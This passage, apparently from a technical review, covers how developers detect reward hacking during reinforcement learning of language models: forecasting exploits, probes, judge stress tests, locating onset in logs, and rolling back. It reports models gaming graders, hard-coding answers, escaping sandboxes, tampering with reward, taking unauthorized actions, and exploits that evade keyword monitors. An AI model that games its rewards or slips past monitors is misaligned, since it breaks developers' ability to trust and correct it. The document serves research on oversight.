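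Anomaly signals, such as sudden changes in reward, output length or the similarity between outputs, take less work than reading and cover every rollout. But they tend to come late. If honest attempts pass 30% of the time and an exploit always passes, an exploit rate of 1% raises the pass rate by 0.7 percentage points. In a batch of 8,192 independent rollouts, chance alone moves the pass rate by about 0.5 points, or by about 1.5 if rollouts for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. An exploit rate of 10% raises the pass rate by 7 points, which is easy to see but looks like ordinary learning. Anomaly signals are therefore most useful for deciding which rollouts people should read next.

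A monitor built for known exploits may catch some new ones if different kinds of cheating share an internal basis, and the GRAFT experiments offer some indirect evidence about this. With the discard neurons still in place, the model trained on the arithmetic game also cheated on LeetCode programming problems, in 40% of rollouts compared with 12% before reinforcement learning. It mostly cheated by writing the expected answers directly into its code, which it couldn't have learned in the game. Deleting the neurons lowered the rate to 10%. However, when Ward and colleagues tried five prompt formats that differed more from those in training, the extra cheating persisted in only one, so developers can't count on a detector for old exploits to cover new ones.

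### Behavior that appears only in some contexts

A policy can have a near-zero rate on every prompt the reviewers try and a high rate on others. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models fine-tuned on examples, without reinforcement learning. Earlier work had shown that a model trained to write insecure code can start misbehaving on unrelated subjects, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. Mixing harmless conversations into the training data seemed to prevent this misbehavior.

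Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on such mixtures and asked them eight open-ended questions. With up to 90% insecure code, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. The researchers then added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the coding examples. The rates rose to 22% and 31% with 20% insecure code, and to 25% and 43% with 90%.

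The cue can be a question's subject as well as its format. GPT-4o was trained on a mixture in which the fish recipes, a fifth of the total, contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to a question about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip instead.

There is less evidence from reinforcement learning, but it supports the same conclusion. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that had learned to cheat in training. Later safety training removed the models' misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where they acted as agents.

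If a context makes up a share w of the rollouts and the behavior rate within it is c, the overall rate is w × c. A context that supplies one rollout in a thousand, with a rate of 25%, contributes 0.025%. Reviewers would need about 12,000 random rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, but only 11 from the right context. If the probe set doesn't include the context, w is zero and reviewers won't see the behavior however many rollouts they sample.

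Training logs are less exposed to this problem than probes and final audits, because the reward can only reinforce an exploit that appears in the logged rollouts. When reviewers find an exploit in one environment's logs, they also learn which cues to test. They can add that environment's format, tools and instructions to the probe prompts at later checkpoints.

Some cues are harder to guess. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on examples that made it adopt a Hitler persona under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without any such instruction, the persona almost never appeared in most of the trained models. But it appeared in a substantial share of answers when the models were told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

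## How early exploits have been caught in recorded runs

Studies of early detection have three goals. A *forecast* predicts an exploit before reviewers have seen any hits, and an *alarm* goes off during the run. *Locating the onset* means working out afterwards when the exploit took hold. Success at one of these tasks may not carry over to another, mainly because they allow different data.

| Task | Data available | Good result |
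|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Starting model, grader, earlier runs, and checkpoints from before the exploit spreads | The right exploit and roughly the right step, known in advance |
| Alarm | Rollouts up to the current step | A short delay and few false alarms |
| Locating the onset | The complete log | A small error in steps |

### Predicting which exploit will spread

Language models that judge math answers can wrongly accept responses such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which of these mistakes a policy would exploit. Before training, they measured how often the starting policy produced each of 14 such patterns and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying these two rates by the number of rollouts per step gives a pattern's *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. With 256 rollouts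 per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of rollouts and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6.

Researchers trained a small Qwen model against seven judges in 36 main runs. An exploit took hold in 12 of the runs, and the first was always the pattern with the highest exposure. Predictions based only on the judge's error rate would have been right in 6 of those 12 runs, and predictions based only on the policy's starting rate in 2. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, one more common and the other better at fooling the judge. Predictions based on exposure were right every time, and each onset fell within a range of steps they had recorded beforehand.

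Onset came roughly in inverse proportion to exposure, which fits the plain gradient better than the replicator rule.

Exposure did not predict what happened after the first exploit became established. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern had replaced the first by step 300 because the judge accepted the other pattern more often.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns through fine-tuning. Before that, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers contained any of them. At that rate, the 4,000 rollouts they used to measure starting rates would contain 0.4 examples on average. Control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

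Deng and colleagues forecast when a known exploit will take over. For each training prompt, their simulator stores the probabilities of a correct solution, an exploit and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws rollouts from these probabilities and updates them using rules learned from real reference runs. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range of likely onset times. They used the simulator to compare different orders of the same training prompts and found orders that let real runs continue 96.6% longer before the exploit took over. The simulator needs reference runs in which a program can detect the exploit, so it can't forecast an unfamiliar one.

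### Estimating rates too low to sample

*Importance sampling* can estimate a rate that is too low for ordinary sampling. Researchers draw samples from a second distribution that leads to the exploit more often, then reduce the weight of each hit to compensate:

estimated rate = average of E × p(y)/q(y)

Here y is the opening of the model's reasoning, p(y) is its probability under the original model, and q(y) is its probability under the second distribution. E is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. Suppose an opening has a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in a hundred under the second distribution. Each exploit that follows this opening counts as 0.0001 of an exploit. If a fifth of attempts with this opening end in an exploit, sampling the original model directly would take about five million attempts to produce one such case.

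The research group EleutherAI tried this on checkpoints of GPT-OSS-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The group generated coding problems with 26 types of exploit and gave each problem a hint explaining the loophole. It then fine-tuned the model on 14 of the types and tested it on ten others. Because this was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, the new exploits spread by generalization and not because they earned reward.

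A useful opening has to lead to exploits and be fairly likely under the original model, because an unlikely opening gets a tiny weight. EleutherAI produced such openings with a method it calls *reasoning interpolation*. It fine-tuned a copy of the model to answer problems with exploits, without reasoning first. When the copy reasons before answering, its reasoning often leads up to an exploit. That reasoning still resembles the original model's, because the fine-tuning examples contained no reasoning. The researchers gave the original model the first part of the copy's reasoning and let it continue. At the first checkpoint, 100-word openings led to exploits 18.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

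| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Rate from direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. Some later ones exceeded 100%, which can happen when a few hits have very large weights. Importance sampling is correct on average, but that average can depend on openings that almost never appear in a sample. EleutherAI's openings steered the model toward exploiting the problem from the start. Most early exploits instead came from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code.

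The researchers confirmed this by searching the reasoning behind real exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, the reasoning behind 62.5% of the 56 exploits contained no such words. By checkpoint 44, this was true of only 17% of 192 exploits. A monitor that looks for talk of cheating could therefore miss most exploits at the stage when catching them is most useful.

The trend in the estimates was more informative than their level. For each exploit type, EleutherAI fitted a slope to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used it to predict whether the type would ever exceed 10% of attempts. It scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a type that later passed 10% had a steeper slope than one that never did. Chance is 0.5. The AUC was 0.90 with two checkpoints and 1.00 with three.

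EleutherAI acknowledges that this test was easy. Six of its 16 cases exceeded 10%, and eight of the other ten came from control training on data without exploits. Predicting which exploits will spread within a single reinforcement learning run is much harder.

### Testing whether the policy understands the loophole

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for a warning signal during reinforcement learning. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with incomplete tests and three loopholes, one of which was to return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer.

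At each checkpoint, they showed the policy a fixed set of solutions that passed these tests but failed the complete tests. They asked it whether each solution was correct, whether these tests would accept it, and what made that possible. Two other language models graded the answers. The checkpoint's score was the share of solutions for which the policy got high marks on all three questions.

On average, the score passed 0.35 at step 124, and the exploit rate reached a sustained 25% at step 164. The score also helped predict growth in the exploit rate even when the current rate was known. Among checkpoints where less than 5% of rollouts were exploits, the average rate 20 steps later was 5% if the score was low and 37% if it was high.

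An exploit that appears in just under 5% of rollouts is easy to detect, since 60 random rollouts would contain at least one example about 95% of the time. At checkpoints with rates this high, the score is more useful for judging how fast the exploit will grow than for finding it.

The score can also stay high when the policy has nearly stopped cheating. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched one branch of the run to a reward based on the complete tests. Exploits fell from 40% of rollouts to 3%, but the score stayed near 0.73 because the policy could still explain the loopholes. An alarm based on the score alone would have stayed on through 80 steps of training with the complete tests.

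The researchers also tracked the same three abilities in the model's internal activations, where they appeared a few steps earlier. But the researchers used directions computed at step 200, after exploits had taken over, so developers would have needed directions from an earlier run to use this as a warning.

### Alarms based on a judge's scores

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, developed an alarm for training in which a language model judges the outputs. Their Evaluator Stress Test makes several altered versions of an output. Some have a different format but the same content, for example with paragraphs turned into bullet points. Others keep the format but paraphrase the content or reduce it to its key information. If Δ_fmt and Δ_cnt are the average drops in the judge's score, the test calculates

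G = Δ_fmt / (Δ_fmt + Δ_cnt)

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. It flags an output if G is above about 0.6, which means that the score depends mainly on format.

The complete system adds two detectors. One looks for correct answers reached by invalid reasoning, and the other tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings. On 1,200 human-labeled examples, Akter and colleagues report a *precision* of 74.2% (the share of flags that were correct) and a *recall* of 78.6% (the share of actual cases that were flagged). These overall figures are identical to those for the best of eight task-judge combinations. The average across all eight is about 72% precision and 76% recall.

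Exploits made up 17% of the examples, far more than when an exploit first appears in a run. At an exploit rate of 1%, the reported recall of 78.6% and false-positive rate of 6.2% would mean that only about 11% of flags were correct.

Akter and colleagues report 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for reinforcement learning in games and simulated robots. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same figures, on the same number of expert-labeled episodes, for six detectors that did not include the stress test, so the figures are weak evidence for the stress test itself.

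In the language-model experiments, where each run had ten checkpoints, the alarm came a median of three checkpoints before human raters stopped preferring the model's answers. On a summarization task, the correlation tracker raised the alarm at checkpoint 4 with one judge and checkpoint 3 with the other. The alarm was triggered by a drop in correlation more than two standard deviations larger than the average drop. If these drops were independent and normally distributed, a healthy run would have a 2.3% chance of a false alarm at each checkpoint and about a 21% chance of at least one over ten checkpoints.

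The correlation tracker also caught exploits that don't depend on format. For confident falsehoods, flattery and invented citations, the tracker had a recall of 67–71%, compared with 11–18% for the stress test alone. But measuring the correlation requires human ratings, which take time to collect. Akter and colleagues tested the system only with judges that stayed fixed during training.

### Probes on a changing model

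Training changes a model's internal activations, so a probe fitted to one checkpoint may work less well on a later one. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) measured this in a Countdown arithmetic game with an exploit called peeking. The researchers fitted a probe to the original model, ran a fixed set of that model's rollouts through later checkpoints, and tested whether the probe could still detect the exploits. The original probe became less reliable at some checkpoints, but a refitted probe scored 0.97–0.98 (apparently AUC) at every checkpoint.

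Refitting doesn't necessarily require new labels, because the text of the rollouts stays the same and only the activations change. But it doesn't replace audits of fresh rollouts.

The checkpoints would also have been too far apart for a timely alarm. The researchers tested the probes at every tenth update, but without countermeasures the peeking rate rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

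*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) trained a probe on outputs from earlier runs of the same training setup and used it to suppress the exploit in new runs. The exploit never took over in runs that reused the earlier random seeds, which mainly set the order of the training data, but the policy still learned some evasive behavior. The researchers consider this approach too expensive for most real training because developers would first have to do each run without the probe to collect the data to train it.

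### Formal change detectors

No published study appears to have tested a change detector with a stated average run length on exploits in a live training run. The nearest is *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies change detection to the rewards of agents that train together, to identify when conditions have changed enough that the agents' past experience may mislead them. This would not be enough to find exploits, because honest learning also raises reward.

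Researchers could use recorded runs to fill this gap without training new models. Deng and colleagues plan to release step-by-step records of their labeled runs. Researchers could draw small samples from these records, as a reviewer would, and run a CUSUM or an e-detector on them. They could then measure the detection delay and count false alarms before onset.

### Finding the onset in a finished log

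Wang and colleagues had planted the biases in their judge, so they had reference onsets to compare against. They built an agent that searches a training log for the onset. The agent can see the prompts, outputs, scores and grading criteria, but not the clean score or the planted bonus. It compares early outputs with late ones, proposes a shortcut that could explain the difference, and measures how common the shortcut is at different steps. It then narrows down the onset by *bisection*, repeatedly checking a step in the middle of the range and keeping the half that contains the rise. If no proposed shortcut holds up, the agent reports nothing.

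| Tasks and planted feature | Reference onset (range) | Agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | missed |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | missed |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

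The best version of the agent, shown here, was off by 120 steps in total. The slow format exploit accounts for 82 of those steps, although the agent's answer for it is within the range that different thresholds gave. Versions of Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, also reported an onset in every run, but their total errors ranged from 198 to 420 steps.

The fixed monitor judged each rollout on its own and missed three of the six exploits. A blessing in a single health answer looks harmless, but it becomes suspicious when most answers from late in training contain one and few early answers do.

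The agent's errors don't indicate how quickly it could have raised an alarm during training, because it read the finished log and could compare step 68 with much later steps. All six runs contained an exploit, so the comparison also gives no false-alarm rate.

Developers can use finished logs to help find out whether training taught a behavior. After discovering incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, or 1.9%, for Claude to review. An earlier, much smaller search had missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access.

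Anthropic also looked for the origin of one problem in those incidents, a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing the task. It found examples in reinforcement learning runs, but their rate did not rise over training, which suggested that the environments did not directly reward it.

### How sampling noise affects bisection

Suppose reviewers want to find when the running example passes 10%, which happens at step 457. Five checks narrow a 600-step range to 19 steps, and at 30 rollouts per check, reviewers read only 150 rollouts. The first check, at step 300, almost certainly points in the right direction because the rate there is only 1%. The second is at step 450, where the rate is 9.1%. About 29% of 30-rollout samples there would have more than 10% hits, and the search would then discard the half that contains the true onset, which no later check could correct.

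The mistake does little harm here, because step 450 is only 7 steps from the true onset. More generally, the error in steps is about the sampling error in the rate divided by how much the rate rises per step. For an exploit that follows the replicator rule, this is

error ≈ 1 / (g × √(n × p × (1 − p)))

where g is the growth of the logit per step, n is the number of rollouts per check and p is the threshold. With 30 rollouts per check in the running example, the error is about 40 steps for a threshold of 10% and 120 steps for a threshold of 1%.

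The problem is worse when an exploit grows slowly. Wang and colleagues' format exploit took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. With 30 rollouts per check, the estimate of when it passed 25% would have an error of about 110 steps. Reducing that error to 25 steps would take nearly 600 rollouts per check.

Bisection also assumes that the rate crosses the threshold only once. If the exploit fades and returns, as in *From Rebound to Remedy*, the search could find the wrong crossing.

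Reviewers can reduce the noise by fitting a growth curve to all their checks, so that the result doesn't depend on one unlucky sample. If they can describe the exploit precisely enough for a program to detect it, they don't need bisection. The program can count every case in the log, and the only remaining noise comes from the size of the batches.

### From an alarm to a rollback

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint that hadn't learned these habits and changed the environments to prevent them from recurring. The report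 gives no rates or step numbers, so the delay between onset and detection is unknown.

Anthropic did not detect an earlier model's tendency to exploit rewards, that of Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training. In a later experiment, it deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to exploits. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and was willing to tamper with its own reward, which suggests what can happen if exploits go uncorrected.

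When a change detector raises an alarm, reviewers first need to confirm it with fresh rollouts, because the rollouts that triggered it tend to overstate the rate. An alarm is more likely when hits happen to be unusually frequent. Reviewers also need to check whether the monitor or the mix of tasks has changed.

Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. It has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A correction to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also clarified that adversarial testing had covered only one key component of the company's monitoring system.

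Pausing the run while an alarm is being confirmed limits the damage. In the running example, suppose a CUSUM raises an alarm at step 425 but training continues for 50 more steps. With batches of 8,192 rollouts, the policy produces about 38,000 more exploits in that time, and the exploit rate doubles from 6.4% to 13%.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity and to pause the activity automatically if nobody can resolve the alert in that time. That limit suits a single dangerous action, which staff can confirm from one rollout, but confirming a small rise in an exploit's rate can take hours of reading.

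Anthropic stopped training pre-release models in its higher-risk environments for several weeks after the incidents it disclosed in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning.

Developers then have to fix the grader or the environment, or the exploit will keep earning reward. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes a method for training agents on several kinds of task, reports that models recovered reference solutions from leftover build files and software caches. In one early run on a set of coding tasks, this happened in 12.33% of all rollouts and 42.84% of those that earned reward. Someone reading only rewarded rollouts would have found the exploit about 3.5 times as often as someone reading a random sample of all rollouts. The developers removed the leaks they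 had identified and protected the test files from tampering.

Such repairs can continue throughout a run. During the training of *Avalon-M1* (2026), developers used rollouts from the run to audit the environments and merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. One environment's feedback included the names of hidden tests, and another's version history contained the correct solution.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of them for problems including exploits, broken tasks and configuration errors.

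Closing one loophole can lead the policy to exploit another. Beigi and colleagues took a checkpoint with an exploit rate of 40% and blocked two of the three loopholes. Sixty steps later, the policy was using the remaining one in 49–61% of rollouts, depending on which one they left open. Developers therefore need to keep running detectors for other exploits after a fix.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint gives more protection than fixing the grader alone. Exploits had become rare in the branch that Beigi and colleagues trained on the complete tests for 80 steps. When they restored the original reward, the exploit rate returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. Developers who continue from the current checkpoint could see an equally fast return if their fix is incomplete.

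The right checkpoint to restore may be well before the alarm. In the running example, going back from step 425 to step 300 leaves the exploit in 1% of rollouts, which is 100 times its starting rate. Going back to step 150 reduces the rate to 0.1% but gives up another 150 steps of training. Small samples can misplace the onset by dozens of steps, so developers need to allow a margin when choosing a checkpoint. They also need to restart the detector from the restored checkpoint, because its old score includes hits from the discarded policy.
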